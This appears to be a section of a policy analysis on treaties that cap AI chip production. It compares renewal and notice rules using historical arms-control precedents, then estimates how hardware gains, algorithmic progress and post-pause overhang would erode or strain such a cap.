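### The Washington naval treaty: two years' notice

The Washington treaty of 1922 resembles a fab cap more closely than the other two because it limited what shipyards could build. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also stopped nearly all new battleship construction for ten years.

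The treaty would run until the end of 1936 and then indefinitely, unless one of the five governments gave two years' notice, which would end it for all of them. It did not need to be renewed, though historians often describe it as having expired.

In 1930 the parties extended the halt on battleships to 1936, and the United States, Britain and Japan added limits on smaller warships. Japan got about 70 percent of the American total for those ships and equality in submarines. Many Japanese naval officers still found the terms humiliating. In December 1934 Japan gave notice, and at a conference in London a year later it demanded equality in all types of ship. Britain and the United States refused, and Japan walked out.

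Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the Washington Naval Treaty ended. That November, Japan began building the Yamato, which was nearly twice the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons per ship and which Japanese engineers had been designing since 1934. These dates are good evidence that governments prepare for the end of a treaty when they can see it coming, but weaker evidence that its end caused the arms race, since Japan had already invaded Manchuria and Germany was rearming.

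Japan also seems to have misjudged which country the treaty restrained more. In July 1940 the US Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships of all kinds, more than four times Japan's old allowance for battleships. A government that resents its quota under a chip cap could make the same error if its rival has more unused capacity.

### Comparing the defaults

A simple calculation shows how much the default matters. Suppose two governments consider a chip cap every five years, and each has a 0.8 probability of wanting it to continue, regardless of what the other wants or what happened last time.

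| Rule | Who can end the cap | Survives one decision | Survives three | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends unless both agree to extend it | Either government | 64% | 26% | New START |
| Continues until one gives notice | Either government | 64% | 26% | Washington treaty |
| Continues until both agree to lift it | Both together | 96% | 88% | MIRI's draft treaty |
| Ends, but either can restore it | Both together | 96% | 88% | JCPOA snapback |

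Under the first rule, both governments must agree to a renewal, so it succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time. Extending a five-year cap to 20 years, the period ControlAI wants, takes three renewals in a row, which succeed 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64 = 26 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance of reaching 20 years, each government would have to be about 98 percent likely to agree to each renewal.

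The first two rules give the same numbers because the calculation assumes that governments always act on what they want. They often don't, as Gersen's point about defaults implies. Suppose that half of the 20 percent is active opposition and the other half is deadlock, such as a parliament that fails to vote in time. Deadlock ends the cap under the first rule but not under the second. Under the second rule, the cap's chance of surviving one decision therefore rises to 81 percent, and its chance of surviving three rises to 53 percent. Someone who wants the parties to be able to leave by choice, but not through deadlock, should prefer a notice rule to an expiry date.

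The third rule protects the cap best, but it is the hardest to sign because each government would be giving the other a permanent veto. The fourth rule seems equally strong in theory but is weaker in practice, because one government can restore a legal limit without being able to make the other obey it, as Europe found with Iran in 2025. Restoring a chip cap also would not remove the chips that fabs had made in the meantime.

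A majority vote makes renewal easier only when there are many parties. If five parties each agree with a probability of 0.8, renewal succeeds 33 percent of the time when it must be unanimous and 94 percent of the time when it needs only a majority. That helps explain why the NPT was easier to extend than New START. A chip cap would depend mainly on the United States and China, and neither would let the other's allies outvote it on something this important.

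### Why consent is not independent

Real governments watch the same events and each other. A frightening AI accident would make both more likely to renew, and several quiet years would make both less likely. If they always made the same decision, a single renewal would succeed 80 percent of the time. If they never objected at the same time, because events that turned one against the cap made the other favor it, a renewal would succeed 60 percent of the time. The 64 percent estimate is therefore not far off for a single renewal.

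The assumption matters much more over several renewals. A government that agreed once will probably agree again, since the same officials and interests tend to remain. If neither government ever changed its first answer, all three renewals would succeed 64 percent of the time, the same rate as for one. But a shift in power between the two countries can make later renewals less likely. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts terms that make leaving harder. If China's fabs were catching up, each renewal on the old quotas would look worse to Beijing than the last.

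Whether each government renews the cap also depends on what would happen without it. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that the renewal of ordinary laws depends on how acceptable key legislators find the permanent policy that would otherwise apply. For a chip cap, the alternative is unlimited production by both countries. A government that dislikes the cap might still renew it because it fears a production race, while one that expects to win that race might refuse to renew a cap it had found tolerable.

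Finally, a refusal to renew may be a bargaining move. If China knew that the United States badly wanted a renewal, it could hold out for a larger quota or for relief from export controls. Sometimes this would work and the cap would continue, but sometimes both governments would hold out too long and a cap that both wanted would end.

### Preparing for the end date

The main objection to a date is that the parties will prepare for it, as critics of the JCPOA feared Iran would and as Japan's ship designers did. Under a cap on AI chip output, a country could still build fabs, use them for phone chips while the cap lasted, and switch them to AI chips afterwards. This would cost much less than keeping the fabs idle. The cap could then end with far more capacity in place than when it began.

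One reply is to keep the terms short. An advanced fab takes several years to build and costs well over $10 billion, so a country could not start and finish one within a two-year term and would have to invest without knowing whether the cap would be renewed. But it could still build across several terms, and a government that feared losing the race might accept the expense as insurance. Limiting new fabs and chipmaking machines as well as output would be more reliable.

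The parties could also vote on renewal early. If they voted at the end of year 3 of a five-year cap, a failed vote would leave two years for more talks. The Washington treaty's two-year notice period had this purpose, and the parties did hold their conference, but Japan also used the period to design the battleship Yamato. Early votes work best when both governments want a deal and need time to find one. They also let a cautious government learn that its rival means to leave before the last day of the cap.

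The parties could also let the cap rise in steps after a failed vote. If it rose by a quarter each year for four years, annual output could reach about 2.4 times its old level before the cap ended. Each side could watch how fast the other expanded, and either could propose a new deal before the gap became large. Inspections would have to continue for the whole period to check that both sides kept to the steps.

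Short terms create more occasions for a renewal to fail. On average, a cap lasts for the length of one term divided by the chance that a renewal fails. If that chance is 36 percent, a cap lasts about 14 years with five-year terms and less than three with one-year terms. For a cap with one-year terms to average 14 years, each government would have to be about 96 percent likely to agree every year. That is possible, since less changes in one year than in five, but the governments would also have to renew the cap during every election campaign and every crisis over Taiwan. A rule that kept the old ceiling in place for a year after a failed vote would give them time to try again.

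## How advancing technology weakens a cap, and what its end releases

AI computing power could grow under a chip cap even if two governments renewed it on time for decades, because engineers keep getting more computing power out of each wafer and chip. Their progress also determines what happens when the cap ends, since fabs can then use everything learned in the meantime.

### How fast AI hardware is improving

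The performance of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Performance per dollar has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023, but unevenly. Epoch AI finds that it barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Total output has grown faster than either. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the end of 2025, the world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

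Most of the recent growth in computing power came from using more wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's fabs finished about 2.5 million advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, and that the share going to the four largest American designers of AI chips rose from 7.1 to about 10 percent. Those designers' wafers rose from about 177,000 to 383,000, or 2.16-fold. Dividing the 2.5-fold growth in computing power by 2.16 leaves a gain of about 16 percent a year in computing power per wafer. This figure is rough because Epoch AI elsewhere puts the 2025 share at about 12 percent, which would leave almost no gain. With either share, a wafer cap in those years would have stopped most of the growth.

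Larger gains per wafer come when AI chips move to a new process node. TSMC began volume production on its 5-nanometer node in 2020, on 3 nanometers at the end of 2022 and on 2 nanometers at the end of 2025, and it plans the next full step, A14, for 2028. AI chips have adopted new nodes some years later. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips both use the 5-nanometer family. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all started moving their AI chips to 3 nanometers only in 2026.

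A cap signed now would therefore leave chip designers at least one working node that they have hardly used for AI. TSMC expects its capacity for 2-nanometer chips and their successor, A16, to grow by 70 percent a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*.

### Node, design, number format and memory

Comparing single dies helps to separate the sources of progress. The H100 has one die close to the largest size that lithography machines can print. Nvidia says its newest AI chip, Rubin, has two such dies. All three dies take up about the same wafer area, so the gain per die is close to the gain per wafer. The table combines Nvidia's specifications for Rubin with the H100's 8-bit speed from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second.

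| Per full-size die | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 80 billion | 168 billion | 2.1-fold | 1.20 |
| Speed on 16-bit numbers | 1.0 petaflops | 2.0 petaflops | 2.0-fold | 1.19 |
| Speed on 8-bit numbers | 2.0 petaflops | 8.75 petaflops | 4.4-fold | 1.45 |
| Speed on 4-bit numbers | 2.0 petaflops (run as 8-bit) | 17.5 petaflops | 8.8-fold | 1.72 |

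Transistors per die doubled in the four years between Nvidia's H100 and Rubin, mostly because of the new node. Speed on 16-bit numbers rose by about the same factor, so the node can explain nearly all of that gain. Speed on 8-bit numbers rose twice as much because Nvidia's designers favored short numbers. Rubin handles 8-bit numbers more than four times as fast as 16-bit ones, instead of the usual two. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit numbers, so Rubin's 4-bit circuits double the gain again.

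Blackwell came out between the two on the H100's node family and shows how little a new design added without a new node. It reaches 10 petaflops on 4-bit numbers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026). That means about 5 petaflops on 8-bit numbers, or 2.5 for each of its two dies. Each die is therefore about a quarter faster than an H100, which came out two years earlier.

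The gains from using shorter numbers will probably run out. AI developers used to work with 32-bit numbers and now use 8 or 4 bits, which Epoch AI says leaves little or no room to shrink further. Gains from new nodes are also slowing. TSMC has advertised that its 2-nanometer node fits only about 15 percent more transistors in the same area than its 3-nanometer node. The yearly gain per wafer is therefore more likely to fall than to rise.

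These figures leave out memory. Rubin's memory moves data 2.8 times as fast as Blackwell's, which matters more for running an AI system than for training one. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Memory makers use their own wafers, so a cap on logic wafers would not limit them.

### How a wafer cap erodes

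Suppose that governments limit AI chips to W wafers a year. If each wafer yields c units of computing power at the start, and g is the yearly growth factor, output in year t is

W × c × g^t.

W stays fixed, so output grows as g^t. The table shows this growth over 8, 10 and 15 years, the durations of the JCPOA's main limits, for an illustrative g of 1.35 and for two measured values.

| g | Basis | 8 years | 10 years | 15 years |
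|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | All AI chips, 2024 to 2025 | 3.3-fold | 4.4-fold | 9.3-fold |
| 1.35 | Illustrative | 11-fold | 20-fold | 90-fold |
| 1.45 | 8-bit speed per die, H100 to Rubin | 20-fold | 41-fold | 263-fold |

The lowest value covers a period in which most AI chips stayed on one node family. The highest covers both a change of node and Nvidia's move to number formats with fewer bits, a step designers can't repeat many times. A ten-year wafer cap would therefore most likely let output grow four- to twentyfold. That would weaken the cap considerably, but uncapped output would rise twentyfold in a little over three years at today's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year.

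A cap would also change g. AI-related chips take up just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and should reach 86 percent in 2027, The Decoder reports. If a cap removed much of that revenue, TSMC would have less money and less reason to develop new nodes. But chip designers who could not get more wafers would have a strong reason to get more out of each one. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

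### What a cap on computing power leaves out

A cap on H100-equivalents stops output measured in that unit from growing, but developers can still find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that, historically, training a system of a given ability has taken a third as many operations each year as the year before.

Suppose training some dangerous system takes 100,000 H100s several months today. On this trend, 10,000 H100s could do it in the same time after 2.1 years. Satellites can reliably spot a data center of that size, about 10 megawatts, but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. After eight years, 15 H100s would be enough, and MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 without monitoring.

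For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first. Fab inspections should work longer, because a secret fab would still be larger and easier to find than a secret cluster that could break the agreement.

The delay from each cap can be estimated by assuming that gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. Without a cap, computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so developers' effective computing power grows 7.5-fold. A cap on computing power reduces that growth to threefold, and a wafer cap with a g of 1.35 reduces it to about fourfold. Ten years under the first cap would then bring as much progress as 5.5 years without one, and ten years under the second as much as 6.9. The two caps differ less than the 20-fold erosion suggests, because algorithms account for most of the remaining growth under either. Both would cause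 less delay than this if a shortage of money or electricity slowed uncapped growth anyway.

The threefold figure is uncertain. It comes from a study of language models up to 2023. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that the study covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, and does not establish the future rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of running openly available models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists these two estimates alongside a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The rough agreement among the three is limited evidence, because one figure is about training, another is about the price of use, and the third is a guess.

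MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a later and much higher estimate. It looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included the later stages of training, and found that the computing power needed to match an earlier level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a system that needs 100,000 H100s today would need fewer than 16 within two to three years. One critic who commented on the post on LessWrong, an online forum, thought it overstated the rate but agreed that threefold a year was too low.

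The higher figures may also apply only if there is no cap. Part of the gain comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a stronger one. If a cap stopped anyone from building stronger models, the gains from distillation would eventually end. Developers also need chips to test new ideas at scale, so a cap on production would slow research somewhat. For planning, threefold a year seems a reasonable lower estimate, but a treaty that depended on the rate staying that low would be fragile.

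### How long the chips last

A fab cap limits yearly output, but the danger depends on how many chips are running. Under a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents a year, the world's stock would settle at 40 million if chips last four years and at 80 million if they last eight.

How long chips last matters less while output is growing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* ignores retired chips because recent sales make up most of the stock. Under a wafer cap that starts at the same 10 million and grows by 35 percent a year, the stock after ten years would be about 540 million with four-year chips and 705 million with eight-year chips, a difference of only 30 percent. The effect of a tighter cap therefore depends more on how long owners keep old chips running.

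Under a cap, owners would probably keep AI chips longer than they do now. According to Epoch AI, frontier developers typically train their last major model on a chip 3.9 years after its release. They usually stop using it because a better chip is available, not because it has failed. With fewer new chips to buy, owners would repair the old ones. A treaty could require them to destroy each chip after a set number of years, and inspectors could check this if they already knew where every chip was.

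### Remedies for erosion

Counting computing power instead of wafers removes the growth in g, as long as the parties agree on what to count. One Rubin chip equals about 4 H100s by 16-bit speed, 9 by 8-bit speed, and 25 by the 4-bit speed that Nvidia advertises for running AI systems. A cap based on 16-bit speed would let fabs make six times as many Rubins as one based on 4-bit speed.

A second approach still caps the number of wafers, which is easier to inspect, but lowers the cap on a schedule. To hold computing power steady when g is 1.35, the cap has to fall by 26 percent a year, to 5 percent of its original level after ten years. The parties have to guess g in advance. If g turned out to be 1.16, computing power after ten years would be about a fifth of what they intended, and if it were 1.45, double. Those errors are large, but much smaller than the 20-fold growth under a fixed cap.

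The parties could instead reset the cap at regular reviews, using measured performance. With a g of 1.35, output would grow 4.5-fold between reviews if they were five years apart, or 1.8-fold if they were two years apart. But if each reset needs a vote, a government that benefits from the growth can refuse.

The leaked plan for Iran's centrifuges avoided that problem with a formula that automatically lowered the permitted number of machines as their measured output rose. A chip treaty could likewise set the number of wafers by dividing the agreed computing power by the latest measured computing power per wafer. If the limit were 10 million H100-equivalents and a wafer yielded 40, fabs could use 250,000 wafers. When designers reached 80 per wafer, the number would drop to 125,000. Unlike the Iranian formula, the chip version should have no minimum. Inspectors could also apply it more easily,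 since they can test a sample chip in an afternoon.

The JCPOA also restricted which centrifuge model Iran could run, and a chip treaty could limit AI chips to the nodes in use when the parties sign. That would remove the largest lasting source of growth in computing power per wafer. But TSMC would keep developing new nodes for phones, so AI designers could move to them as soon as the treaty ended.

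None of these remedies slows the improvement in algorithms. To offset a threefold yearly gain by cutting production, governments would have to reduce a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents to about 170 after ten years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict AI research itself, though they call this controversial and normally a bad idea. They also worry about sudden advances. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Entirely new methods, another of their worries, might need far fewer chips.

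Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce a research ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. This might work for large laboratories, but a few people working privately on mathematics would be much harder to catch, and AI systems that can do research would add research capacity that inspectors could not monitor through interviews. Scher and colleagues want a halt before such systems exist, partly because the systems' discoveries could make up for limits on hardware.

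| Remedy | Hardware output after ten years, if g is 1.35 | Algorithmic gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wafer cap | 20-fold | Continue | Erodes from the first year |
| Cap on computing power | No growth in the unit counted | Continue | Designers improve what the unit leaves out |
| Wafer cap that falls 26 percent a year | No growth | Continue | Depends on a forecast of g |
| Reset every five years | Up to 4.5-fold before each reset | Continue | Needs a new agreement each time |
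| Automatic formula | Little growth between measurements | Continue | Needs an agreed test of performance |
| Limits on AI research, with a fixed wafer cap | 20-fold | Slow down | Inspectors cannot count ideas |

An automatic formula combined with wafer inspections seems the best of the hardware remedies. Whether governments should also limit research depends on how long they want the cap to last, because algorithmic gains might be tolerable over two or three years but would overwhelm any limit on hardware over ten.

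### Why a pause might make the later jump worse

Opponents of a pause argue that it would create an overhang, capability that a limit holds back and developers could realize quickly once it ends. Without a cap, each generation of AI is somewhat more capable than the last, so people can find its faults while the damage is still small. Under a cap, engineers keep improving nodes and designs they are not allowed to use at scale. When the cap ends, companies apply years of improvements at once. Safety researchers, who have studied only the weaker systems, then have months to deal with problems that would otherwise have appeared over several years.

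The objection is most serious for a cap on computing power, because the best remedy for erosion also creates the largest hardware overhang. If such a cap lasted ten years with a g of 1.35, fabs would by the end need only a twentieth of the original wafers to reach the ceiling. If they then returned to the original number, they could raise output 20-fold without building any new logic capacity. Under a fixed wafer cap, that growth would already have happened gradually.

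Fabs could also switch lines from other products. According to The Decoder, the research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers now used for smartphones would be enough to make about 700,000 more Rubin chips. Those chips would have as much computing power as about 6 million H100s, or more than a third of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025.

A jump of this kind would shorten the delay but not cancel it. In the earlier calculation, ten years under a computing-power cap brought as much progress as 5.5 years without one, a delay of 4.5 years. A 20-fold increase in hardware is worth about a year and a half of uncapped progress, so about three years of delay would remain. The main drawback would be the speed of growth, since effective computing power could grow 60-fold in the first year after the cap, compared with 7.5-fold in an uncapped year.

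Better algorithms add less to the overhang than people often assume. If a cap covers only chip production, developers can run a new algorithm on their existing chips at once, so its effects appear during the cap. Under a treaty that also limits training runs, as MIRI's draft does, developers would have to wait to use new algorithms, which would accumulate unless the treaty also restricted research.

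### What earlier pauses released

The nuclear testing moratorium is perhaps the closest precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and within two months exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The two superpowers carried out about 110 tests in 1958 and about 175 in 1962, so they tested much more after the pause than before it.

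Whether the pause increased testing overall is less clear. The superpowers averaged about 60 tests a year from 1959 to 1962, compared with about 50 in 1957 and 110 in 1958, when both were hurrying to finish before the moratorium. The episode supports the claim that governments prepare during a pause and then move quickly, but it doesn't show that they end up further ahead than if they had never stopped.

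AI has had an overhang of its own. Companies had been making powerful graphics chips for video games for years before researchers used two of them in 2012 to train AlexNet, an image-recognition system that far outperformed its rivals. Other researchers soon followed, and the computing power used for leading systems grew quickly. But that growth took more than a decade, in part because companies first had to decide that larger systems were worth the money, something they would already know when a cap ended.

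The rush to supply AI chips after ChatGPT's release is therefore a better guide to how fast output could grow after a cap ends. Nvidia shipped about 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023 and 422,000 in the fourth, according to Epoch AI. Nobody had capped production beforehand, but the figures show how fast a manufacturer with a finished design and access to existing fabs can respond to demand.

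But skills can fade when nobody uses them. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it took years to relearn the process, because most of the staff had left and the records were poor. A long cap could also disperse the teams that know how to run a cluster of 100,000 chips. Knowledge of algorithms and chipmaking would fade less, because researchers publish algorithms and factories would still make chips for phones.

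### How quickly fabs could respond

New fabs are slow to build. TSMC broke ground on its first fab in Arizona in April 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. A less advanced plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took from April 2022 to December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in March 2026 that TSMC would be short of capacity for at least two more years, even with customers asking for every chip it could make. If governments had kept fabs from expanding during the cap, companies would need about three years after it ended to add much new logic capacity.

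This reply fails if phone fabs can switch to AI chips, as SemiAnalysis's figures suggest they can. The later steps, memory and packaging, are a better obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about a tenth of its advanced logic wafers. Phones would keep logic fabs busy during a cap, but memory and packaging plants built for AI would have few other customers, so their owners would have little reason to expand them.

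Packaging can still grow faster than logic. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 at the end of 2024 and about 70,000 by the end of 2025. A cap that covered memory and packaging plants as well as chip output would therefore slow the release, though probably by a few years at most. The treaty notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's founder and its president, already propose stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips.

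Supporters of a pause also reply that safety research advances while the cap is in force. That is true of work that needs few chips, such as studying how existing systems work inside. It is much less certain that the results would carry over to systems many times larger, and the overhang argument is hardest to answer on this point. If safety methods have to be tested on each new generation, years spent on weak systems are a poor substitute for a slow increase after the cap ends.

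### Ending a cap abruptly or in steps

A treaty can require that slow increase. Suppose a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents a year has lasted ten years and chips last four years, so 40 million are in operation. Fabs could now make 200 million a year with the number of wafers they used at the start. The table shows the stock, in millions of H100-equivalents, after the cap begins to end, if fabs never exceed 200 million a year.

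| How the cap ends | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abruptly, with memory and packaging ready | 230 | 420 | 610 | 800 |
| Abruptly, with packaging growing 2.6-fold a year | 56 | 114 | 279 | 469 |
| Ceiling doubles every year | 50 | 80 | 150 | 300 |
| Ceiling rises by half every year | 45 | 58 | 81 | 122 |

In the first case, the world's AI computing power rises almost sixfold in a year, the jump that opponents of a pause fear. In the second, packaging plants limit growth to no more than about 2.5-fold in any year. Governments cannot count on that limit, because a company that expects the cap to end can build packaging plants in advance unless the treaty forbids it.

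Doubling the ceiling every year would do little at first, since packaging alone might hold growth to nearly the same level for two years. To slow growth, the yearly increases have to be well below what the industry could manage by itself. If the ceiling rises by half each year, the stock triples in four years, and output doesn't reach 200 million until the eighth year. If someone discovered a serious fault in new AI systems at the end of year 2, there would be 58 million H100-equivalents instead of 420 million, and the parties could freeze the ceiling while researchers worked on the problem.

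Slow steps delay more of the benefits, and they are hardest to enforce at the start. In year 1 of the slowest schedule, fabs could make 13 times what the ceiling allows, and in year 4 still about four times. A government that broke the schedule early would gain the most over a rival that kept to it, so inspectors would need full access for years after the parties agreed to end the cap. Keeping packaging and memory capacity close to the ceiling during those years would reduce the temptation, because a cheating government would first have to build plants that its rival could see.
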